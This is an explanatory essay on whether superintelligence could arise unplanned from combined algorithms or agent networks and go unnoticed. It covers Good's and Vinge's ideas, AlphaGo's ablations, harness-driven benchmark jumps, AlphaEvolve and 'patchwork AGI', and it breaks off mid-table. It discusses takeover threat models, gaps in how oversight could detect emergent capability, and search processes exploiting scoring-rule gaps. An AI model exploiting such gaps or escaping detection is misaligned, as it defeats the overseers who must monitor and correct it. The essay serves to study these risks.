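# Accidental emergence of superintelligence from combined algorithms, and whether it would be noticed

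## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

The accidental emergence of superintelligence is a hypothetical event in which an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field arises without anyone having planned the step that produced it. In the fullest version of the idea, existing algorithms or AI programs come together in a way that suddenly works, and the people responsible neither see it coming nor recognise it once it has happened. Parts of the idea are more than sixty years old, and the suggestion that it could happen by accident goes back at least to a few sentences in a 1993 essay.

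Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly any mental task that humans can routinely do. Superintelligence is far more capable than that, and "takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years, though some writers reserve "fast" for minutes or days and extend "slow" to decades. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each gain speeds up the next. The singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and human forecasts fail.

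The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that the intelligence explosion is now often called the singularity. But the explosion is a process that might bring about the singularity, which is a limit on what humans can foresee. Using the terms loosely makes it hard to agree on whether the singularity has happened. In August 2026, Live Science reported in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that the two executives thought AI might already have reached that point. Musk cited AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who takes the word to mean a step beyond AGI, called the idea laughable. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, granted that AI was slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI, and compared this to the long history of using tools to make better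 tools.

### Good's explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His best-known statement of the idea is in Good (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

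Any machine that meets the definition must be better at design than human engineers, because "all the intellectual activities" includes engineering. The argument leaves open how much better each generation of machines would be and how long it would take to build. Those two quantities determine whether the result is an explosion or gradual improvement.

Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be built deliberately. The same paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought its designers would first need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His paper is the source for what might follow the first superhuman machine, but it doesn't argue that such a machine could emerge by accident.

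Parts of the claim appear in an earlier text, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good supposed that engineers might build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but spending a small percentage more on top of that would produce one with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton. If so, a small final increase in spending could take a project from ordinary to extraordinary ability. Good also suggested that the solution might be a machine that combined known kinds of part, joining brain-like networks to the features of an ordinary computer. He expected machines to link up and act as one, and wrote that with close enough communication it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

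In a note at the end of the chapter, Good passes on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural nets may be very misleading when the nets have too few components. The comparison was with scale effects in mechanical engineering, where a small model can be a poor guide to how the full-sized structure behaves. Neither the warning nor the comparison is evidence. Good guessed 1978 for the date, "for what it is worth", and thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling but probably did not.

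### Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge gave an early statement of the whole idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity; links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain.

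He argued for a runaway by analogy. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at far higher speed would pull ahead of people in the same way.

Vinge thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic and that the team had been "just tweaking some parameters". If networked computers were by then common in ordinary devices, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

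Vinge did not explain why a change of parameters should turn a catatonic system into a superhuman one. The closest he came to a mechanism was earlier in the essay, where he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and inferred that self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. The first program that worked would then have a large surplus of computing power available. This makes a jump easier to imagine, but it depends on the software arriving late and all at once, and Vinge gave no reason to expect it to arrive all at once.

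He also expected more warning signs as the singularity approached. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, truly productive work would fall to a shrinking elite, and the long-predicted technological unemployment would arrive. Radical ideas would spread faster. Their lead time seemed to him to have fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that his imagination might just be fading with age. The idea of a singularity would become commonplace, but the event might still be a great surprise. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it, and none of the world's very powerful machines would ever wake up.

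So in Vinge's account, the trigger and its date would be a surprise, but people could watch the general progress toward superintelligence for years beforehand. They would hardly overlook the trigger once it had happened, since he placed the "Post-Human era" a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two.

The essay also describes a second scenario, in which computers and networks raise human ability. Vinge called this intelligence amplification, and he thought it was already happening, in most cases without its developers recognising it. His main example was the Internet. He believed that the computer systems of his day would have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups where administrators helped one another. He thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing faster than anything else on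 his list of projects and might reach the singularity first. In this scenario people do fail to notice what is happening, but the process is gradual. Later readers can easily merge it with Vinge's other scenario, which is sudden, into a single event that is both sudden and unrecognised.

### Four parts that can come apart

The claim has four parts: superintelligence would arise unplanned, it would come from combined algorithms, it would arrive suddenly, and it would go unnoticed. Each part can be true while the others are false.

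Emergence is accidental, or unplanned, when no builder aimed for or expected the capability from the step that produced it. A company that has announced it is trying to build superintelligence could still create it accidentally in a routine update.

An ability is "produced by combination" when it comes from joining components that don't have it on their own. These components can include a model, a search method, a memory, a tool or an agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps on its own).

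In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures how sudden an advance is by the number of years of past progress it delivers at once. If a score has been rising by 5 points a year and one advance adds 50, that is a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts regards anything much larger as rare in the history of technology. By this measure, fast progress is not necessarily sudden. If a score has been doubling every few months, an enormous change within one year may be exactly on trend.

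"Unnoticed" can mean that people did not foresee an event or that they did not recognize it once it happened. People may identify an event within an hour even if they did not expect it. A failure to recognize an event appears as detection lag, the time it takes the people responsible to recognize it after it happens.

Some parts of the claim can be true without the others, as two invented cases show. In the first, a company trains a single large model, hoping to reach AGI some years later, and finds on the first day of testing that the model outperforms the company's scientists at everything. This happens suddenly and surprises the model's makers, but they planned the project, did not combine systems, and noticed at once. In the second, thousands of firms spend a decade connecting their software agents to one another. Each connection is ordinary, but at some point the combined system can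 do things that no firm or government can, and nobody has the job of testing it as a whole. Its abilities emerge gradually from the combination, without anyone planning or noticing them.

The split matters for probability too, since a conjunction can be no more probable than its least probable part. Writing C for combination, U for unplanned, S for sudden and N for unnoticed, and taking all of them as conditional on superintelligence arriving at all:

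P(C, U, S, N) = P(C) × P(U | C) × P(S | C, U) × P(N | C, U, S)

If each step has a probability of one half, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the product is one sixteenth, or about 6%. The conditions in the formula affect these probabilities. Combination probably makes an unplanned result more likely, because a set of components can be joined in more ways than anyone can test. A sudden jump leaves less time for foresight, but a large jump is also easy to notice afterwards. An unplanned superintelligence would be alarming even if everybody noticed it, so the concern is broader than the conjunction.

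### Emergence and aftermath

Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) separates two hypotheses that writers on AI risk had often discussed as one. The first, which he calls "sudden emergence", is a jump from mostly inconsequential systems to very capable ones. The second, the "explosive aftermath", is rapid growth in capability after AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it, and adds that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave unclear which they mean.

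The term "fast takeoff" has the same problem. If takeoff begins at roughly human-level AI, its speed describes only what happens afterward, not whether the world had ten years of increasingly impressive systems beforehand or none. Yet writers commonly use the phrase for the whole experience of being overtaken. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's survey of the dispute over takeoff speed, describes a fast takeoff as one that comes without much warning, though the amount of warning depends on what happens before AGI. An argument that progress will be explosive after AGI can therefore seem to show that AGI will arrive without warning, while evidence of smooth progress so far can seem to rule out a later explosion.

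An argument for one of these hypotheses need not support the other. Good's argument covers what happens after the first ultraintelligent machine exists. It doesn't address how that machine arrives, so it is compatible with decades of visible, gradual progress. Steven Byrnes, however, expects in *Foom & Doom 1* that a future kind of AI will pass from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thinks the takeoff would probably be extremely sharp even without recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. He describes this belief as unusual, and as wildly different from what has happened with large language models.

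Superintelligence could arrive by sudden accident in two ways. The accidental step could be large enough to carry a system far past human level, as in Byrnes's picture. Or the step could produce a system near human level, which then rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. The second route requires a smaller accidental step, but it also assumes that the system could and would improve itself quickly. Otherwise the accident would produce a surprising AGI but not a superintelligence. The slow, unrecognised accumulation in Vinge's quieter story requires neither sudden emergence nor rapid self-improvement. The difficulty is explaining how so large a change could go unnoticed for so long.

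### Three forms of accident

Writers have imagined different ways superintelligence could emerge by accident, and the way it emerged would affect who could notice it.

In the case of Vinge's startled researcher, a small change to one system produces a new ability. A team might alter a setting, train the model a little longer or make it somewhat larger. The team owns the system, knows what it changed and can compare the system's behaviour before and after. If it misses the new ability, that is probably because it did not run the right test. The relevant evidence is about whether abilities appear abruptly as developers enlarge or adjust models.

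A new assembly of known parts is closer to Good's remark about joining brain-like networks to an ordinary computer. Somebody connects a language model to a search method, a memory and a set of tools, and the combined system does what none of its parts could. This person need not have built any of the parts, and may work far from the laboratories that did. Each developer may have tested its own component carefully and found nothing alarming, because no single component had the ability. The person who combined them presumably had some purpose in mind, so the result is accidental in the sense that it goes far beyond that purpose.

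Finally, a network of separate agents may have no builder. Many parties run their own agents for their own ends, the agents trade information and services, and the network as a whole has a general ability that no single member has. Some writers call this patchwork AGI. The idea goes back to Vinge's network that wakes up. Good's linked machines are similar but more controlled, since he expected a hierarchy and wanted the United Nations in charge. An open network need not have a central authority, and it has no first day of testing. Even whether a new intelligence has appeared depends partly on where its boundary is drawn, which is Good's point about whether linked machines count as one machine or several.

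The forms can overlap. A slight adjustment to a widely used model changes every assembly that contains it and every network those assemblies belong to, so a developer could cause an accident in systems it has never seen.

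## How can combined algorithms do what none of them can do alone?

A simple way to get a new ability from existing algorithms is to join a generator, which proposes answers, to a checker, which tests them. The pair can find right answers even if the generator is almost always wrong and the checker can't produce any answers itself, because recognising a right answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a calculator can check that two numbers multiply to give a third, but finding the factors of a very large number can take a computer years.

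### Generators and checkers

Suppose that a generator gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and that the checker never makes a mistake. If each try is independent of the others, the chance of at least one right answer in n tries is:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

With 60 tries, the pair succeeds about 95% of the time, even though each of the generator's tries has only a 5% chance of success.

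More tries can make up for a weak generator only if the checker is reliable. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 60 tries, the generator produces an average of 3 right answers and 57 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 3 right answers and about 2.85 wrong ones, so only about 51% of the accepted answers are right. On harder problems, that share is much lower. A generator that is right once in a thousand tries needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of success, and by then the checker has accepted, on average, about 150 wrong answers and 3 right ones.

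The calculation also assumes that the generator's failures are random. If it always solves 5% of problems and never solves the rest, 60 tries are no better than one. Real generators fall between these two cases.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a real pair of this kind from 2021. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of mathematical word problems, and a checker picked the one it rated highest. The pair outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that answered directly and had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. The checker was the same kind of model as the solver, trained a little further to judge solutions, so the two parts were nearly identical. This extra training used about 0.05% of the original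 training computation, though each answer then took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is the best-documented early case of combined algorithms reaching the level of top human players. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo combines several components to narrow the search.

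The policy network suggested moves by giving each legal move a probability. It had learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. A rollout provided a second estimate by having a much faster and cruder program play the game out to the end. The tree search used all three to explore possible continuations, favoring moves that had done well so far and moves that the policy network rated highly but the search had rarely tried. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout.

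Silver and colleagues then removed components and rated the playing strength of each remaining version on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means a 79% chance of winning. Every version had five seconds per move on a single machine.

| Components in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network, rollouts, tree search | 2890 |
| Policy network, rollouts, tree search | 2416 |
| Policy network, value network, tree search | 2177 |
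| Value network, rollouts, tree search | 2077 |
| Value network, tree search | 1655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts, tree search | 1457 |

The versions without the policy network used a simpler program to suggest moves. The strongest rival program, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1929. No version with only one of the three components (the policy network, the value network and rollouts) reached that rating, but every version with two exceeded it, and the full program was almost 1,000 points above it. A larger version that ran on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

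The ratings also suggest that somebody who had tested the smaller combinations could have made a fair guess at the strength of the full program. Adding the policy network to rollouts and search gained 959 points, and adding the value network instead gained 620. If those gains had added up, the full program would have reached 3036. A similar sum that starts from the value network and search gives 2599. The true figure lies between the two.

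A component's strength by itself was a poorer guide to how well it would work in the combined program. The team also trained a second policy network through games against earlier versions of itself. It beat the first network in more than 80% of games when neither used search, but the first worked better inside AlphaGo. The researchers thought this was because people choose a wide range of promising moves, which gives the search more to explore, while the second network concentrated on the single best move. In another test, they improved a policy network by averaging its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. This network won 69% of games against AlphaGo's own policy network without search, but only 5% with search, presumably because each evaluation took more than eleven times as long.

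AlphaGo was a planned combination. A team joined two existing methods, neural networks and tree search, to play Go, measured each version and knew what it had built. The result still surprised outsiders, who had expected a program to need at least another decade to beat a professional at full-sized Go. AlphaGo therefore shows that known parts can achieve far more together than any of them does alone, but it is not an example of accidental emergence.

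### Adding parts to a finished model

AlphaGo's designers built its components to fit together. With language models, it became common to add parts after the expensive training was over, often outside the laboratory that had trained the model. The software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop is called a harness, or scaffolding.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed additions of this kind up to 2023, including tools, better prompts, harnesses, methods of choosing between several answers, and better data for a short round of further training. They compared the additions by how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C does as well with the addition as a model trained with C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the additions had a gain above 5 on the relevant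 tasks, and some had a gain above 20. The one-off computation they required was typically less than 1% of that used in the original training.

The gains were often narrow. One system, Toolformer, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat a model that had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Its translation did not improve significantly, even though it could use the translation system.

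Some additions let a model do things it could not do alone, and then the ratio has no meaning. In one 2023 experiment, researchers connected copies of GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a robot that handles liquids. Given a single general instruction, the system could look up a procedure, write code for the robot and synthesise a chemical. GPT-4 planned the synthesis and the robot handled the liquids, and neither could have done the other's part. But the researchers had connected the parts for this purpose.

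The figures are rough, partly because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, whose authors had reason to choose tasks on which their methods did well. A ratio can also be high because extra training does little for a particular task, rather than because the addition does a lot. The team found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when it repeated that estimate with more recent models.

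The effect of stacking many additions matters more for the accidental case. If the gains multiplied, ten additions that were each equivalent to five times as much training would together be equivalent to nearly ten million times as much. Davidson and colleagues found their largest gains where researchers had combined several methods, but they put little confidence in those estimates and suspected diminishing returns. Their data on AlphaCode, a program that solves programming problems, is consistent with diminishing returns. Its developers made six changes one after another, and the share of problems solved by a version with a billion parameters rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six changes lowered the score slightly.

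Because additions are cheap, more people might also stumble on a powerful combination. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can attach parts to one, in the review's words, "potentially in unanticipated ways".

### One model, two harnesses

A more recent result shows how much a harness can matter for a leading model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores were published on the same day in September 2026.

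The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. When both run at the maximum setting, the model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scores 17.5% and 98.0%. Better memory also reduced the cost of the maximum-setting runs from about $26,000 to about $17,000.

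OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly on these games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and condensing old material tripled the model's results. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which the leaderboard showed no leading model getting past the first.

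ARC Prize treats GPT-6 Astra's lower score, 62.7%, as the comparable one because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness instead measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement in the model itself.

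It is debatable whether the second harness gave Astra a new ability or let it make better use of an existing one. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since changing what the software remembers took the same model from failing over a third of the test to passing almost all of it. Anyone who had tested only the first version would have badly underestimated the second. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

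In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code, and it began to make its own components. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat and another to predict patrol movements. It also wrote a checker, in the sense used above, that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. The people who built the harness had not chosen these components, so this is closer to an unplanned combination than AlphaGo was, though each program served the game the model had been told to play.

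### Searching for algorithms automatically

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the generator-and-checker method to algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system that keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. Language models alter some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores the new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the population, and that the system preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of solution.

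Over many rounds, this process can find programs that the language model would be unlikely to write in one attempt. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities).

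The method does not depend on one company's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type, which equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. It also outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems when all three had the same settings and budget. The second comparison is stronger evidence because the first compares new runs with figures that AlphaEvolve's developers reported.

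A system that tries out thousands of programs without supervision still needs a good deal of human direction, which makes an accident less likely than it might seem. The user has to supply a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. If a scoring rule has a gap, the search tends to find programs that exploit it, which is the same problem as a checker that accepts wrong answers.

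The evaluator also limits what kind of accident could happen, because the search keeps only programs that score well on the chosen task. It would keep a program with much broader abilities only if those abilities also raised its score. An accidental superintelligence is therefore less likely to come from a search with a narrow goal, such as faster matrix multiplication, than from one with a broad goal, where general ability would improve the score directly.

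### The arithmetic of recombination

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Twenty parts make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a twenty-first part adds 20 pairs and 190 triples. If groups of any size count, twenty parts allow more than a million combinations. A combination that works can also become a part in further combinations.

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on the combining of existing ideas into new ones, which he compared to the way plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates his theory with numbers. A society starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. Most pairs are useless (chicken ice cream, for example), but if 1% of all pairs work, the society gains 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which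 yield about 61 more ideas. Growth looks steady for a few rounds, but then the number of untried pairs rises from 1.6 million in the fifth round to 153 million in the sixth.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, study a more general version, based on an equation from earlier work by Koppl and colleagues:

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i), summed over i from 1 to M(t)

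Here M(t) is the number of items at time t, and C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The factor αᵢ sets how often a group of i items produces something new, and it is smaller for larger groups because useful large combinations are harder to find and test.

Steel and colleagues modeled this as a random process and calculated how long the growth takes. Their example starts with 10 items, and when there are n items, new ones arrive at an average rate of 1.01^n − 1 per unit of time. The eleventh item therefore takes almost 10 units to arrive on average. The rate rises to nearly two items per unit when there are 100 items, and to about 21,000 per unit when there are 1,000. The number of items becomes infinite after about 242 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. Growing from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of those units, and all later growth takes about 47.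 No real process reaches infinity, but the curve has the long quiet period and sudden rush that people imagine.

The outcome is less certain when items can also disappear, as carriages and harness shops did after the invention of the car. In ten simulated runs with a small rate of loss, seven ended in an explosion and three in extinction. Once a run reached about 100 items, the explosion followed quickly, but before that either outcome was possible.

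The model gives only limited support to the idea of a sudden accident. It counts items but doesn't measure how capable they are, so the number of useful AI combinations could explode without any of them being superintelligent. Because the same rule produces both the plateau and the explosion, someone who knew the rule and its parameters could usually predict the date of the explosion to within about 10%, although it would surprise anyone who judged only by the slow early growth. In real technology, nobody knows the parameters, and they may change.

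The main objection is that most combinations are useless, and somebody has to test them to find the useful ones. The equation includes a low success rate but puts no limit on how much testing people can do. Weitzman himself concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

At the essay's assumed cost of $1 million per test, the entire US economy of 2020 could pay for about 21 million tests a year. That is enough for the first five rounds of the example but far too few for the sixth. From then on, growth depends on the resources available for testing rather than the number of possible combinations.

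Good combinations may also become harder to find. The essay describes a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones in which the quality of new combinations follows a bell curve. When the best existing technology is only average, it takes two tries on average to beat it. When the best is one standard deviation above average, it takes about six, and at five standard deviations, more than three million. In the model, this growing difficulty cancels out the explosive growth in the number of combinations, so progress continues at a steady rate.

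AI could speed up the search, but it can't try every combination. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports an argument by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that even a superintelligence would eventually face too many combinations to search efficiently. 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. A good search skips most combinations, as AlphaGo's policy network did with most legal moves, but it needs a guide to which ones are promising.

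Testing is easiest when a computer can score the result by itself, as with Go or the speed of a program, and AI systems can then try combinations much faster than people can. Testing whether a combination is generally intelligent is much slower because it requires many different kinds of task. Someone who combines components for a narrow purpose, and tests them only for that purpose, could discard a far more capable system or use it without learning what else it can do.

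## Could general ability arise in a network of agents that nobody designed as one system?

Someone who joins components for a narrow purpose can at least examine the whole combination, but nobody can when the agents belong to thousands of different owners. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI might first appear in such a network, through agents whose skills complement one another, a hypothesis it calls patchwork AGI. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are concerned that most safety methods assume a single system that one developer can test and correct.

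### How a patchwork would work

The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI abilities are uneven. A model can reason well about a doctoral-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents that share a model also differ because their harnesses give them different tools and routines. A harness designed for legal work may make an agent better at that work and worse at other things. Developers who only want a good product therefore end up producing specialists.

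Delegation could turn these specialists into something more general. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one that can, and if no agent can do it, the agents split it into parts or restate it. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends Agent B, which can search, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends in those figures and the market news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary, completing a financial analysis that no agent in the group could produce alone.

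Much of this depends on who has which tool. An agent that could search, read filings and run code might write the report alone. The case for a patchwork is stronger when no single owner can gather the parts, perhaps because some of the data is private or a skill required expensive training.

Agents also need a way to find and understand one another. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol let them do this, and an agent that follows these standards can use tools and services its developer never planned for. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

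They argue that a leading model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This demand supports many specialists, together with software that sends each job to the right one. The density of the network depends on the cost of connecting an agent and putting it to work. The network stays sparse if that cost stays high, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

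Falling prices could also work against the specialists. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Tomašev and colleagues had already argued that a specialist may still be slightly cheaper than a general model. But a buyer who uses specialists also has to find them, connect them and check their work, which may cost more than the buyer saves. If most buyers settle on one general model for everything, general ability will probably appear in that model first.

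People could supply whatever abilities the network still lacked. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the hypothesis trivial, since almost any system looks general with a capable person inside it. They think it matters who is in charge. In their view, a network that sets its own objectives and hires people only for physical or narrow specialist jobs would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. A technician who replaces a disk for it might not know what the work is for.

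### Slow accumulation or a better orchestrator

A network could become general gradually, as its agents gain skills and each new connection lets it do a few more tasks. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a sudden route, in which the agents already have the skills and a person or an automated process introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing tasks and choosing agents. They don't rule out a patchwork with no central orchestrator, in which agents find one another in public directories and buy the skills they need.

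An invented example shows how a better orchestrator could have such a large effect. Suppose a job has ten steps, the network has a capable agent for each, and one wrong choice of agent ruins the job. An orchestrator that chooses correctly half the time finishes about one job in a thousand (0.5^10). One that chooses correctly 90% of the time finishes about 35% of jobs (0.9^10), even though the agents are no better. The jump would be smaller if the network could notice a wrong choice and try again.

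A model that can coordinate other agents might arrive in a routine update. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to have to design groups of agents as carefully as they would build a company. Instead, models learned to organise work, as they had learned other skills.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not recognise a patchwork AGI immediately. Tests of individual agents would miss it, and if it emerges gradually, there may be no particular moment to detect. They propose tracking what groups of agents can do together. They worry about networks that become general spontaneously, because a team deliberately building a modular AGI could at least include safeguards.

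### Three ideas of what counts as general

An earlier version of the idea is Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model. As Tomašev and colleagues describe it, Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from the coordination of many services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. His claim is bolder than theirs in one respect, because it concerns superintelligence. They add an account of how to keep such a collection safe. They also draw on philosophical work on group agents, which holds that a corporation can have aims of its own, and on the way market prices combine information that no single trader has.

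Genewein and colleagues begin at a later stage, asking how AI might progress once AGI exists. They describe four routes to superintelligence, which could run in parallel: larger systems, new kinds of AI, AI that improves AI, and large groups of agents. On the last route, the group adds to a general ability that each agent already has, whereas no agent in a patchwork AGI has that ability on its own.

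Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, requires less than either. He is replying to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence applies a few compact ideas to many problems. Their main example is the inverse square law, which describes both gravity and electric force. They deny that a vast collection of narrow calculators would be intelligent, however many problems it solved. Kilov answers that most human expertise looks like such a collection. In one experiment, people read about a general who divides his army so that it can converge on a fortress from several directions. Only 3 of 15 then thought of using the same solution on a tumour, by treating it with weak rays from several directions. Surgeons' experience did not predict how well they did on a surgical simulator, and chess experts lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

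Kilov concludes that if people count as intelligent, so should an "archipelago of experts", a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no shared principles and few links between them. He thinks AGI of this kind may already be forming.

The three accounts differ on how a system would handle a problem that no existing specialist covers. A single AGI could learn the new subject. A patchwork AGI could divide the problem among agents that each know part of it. An archipelago might have no answer. People routinely learn new jobs, so a fixed set of modules would fall short of AGI unless it had some way to add new ones. Kilov could reply that human experts often have no answer either. But Kilov's evidence shows that expertise is narrow once people have it, and doesn't address their ability to acquire more. A surgeon who can't transfer a skill to a neighbouring procedure can still train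 for that procedure.

His looser standard would also make the arrival of AGI less important. Under that standard, adding one more ordinary module could produce AGI without major consequences.

### Groups against single agents at equal cost

A group of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, so it may do better for that reason alone. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage as far as they could by giving single agents and groups the same instructions, tools and total reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

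The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised group, the agents debated until they agreed. A hybrid group had an orchestrator and also let the agents talk to one another. The table gives average success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

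| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
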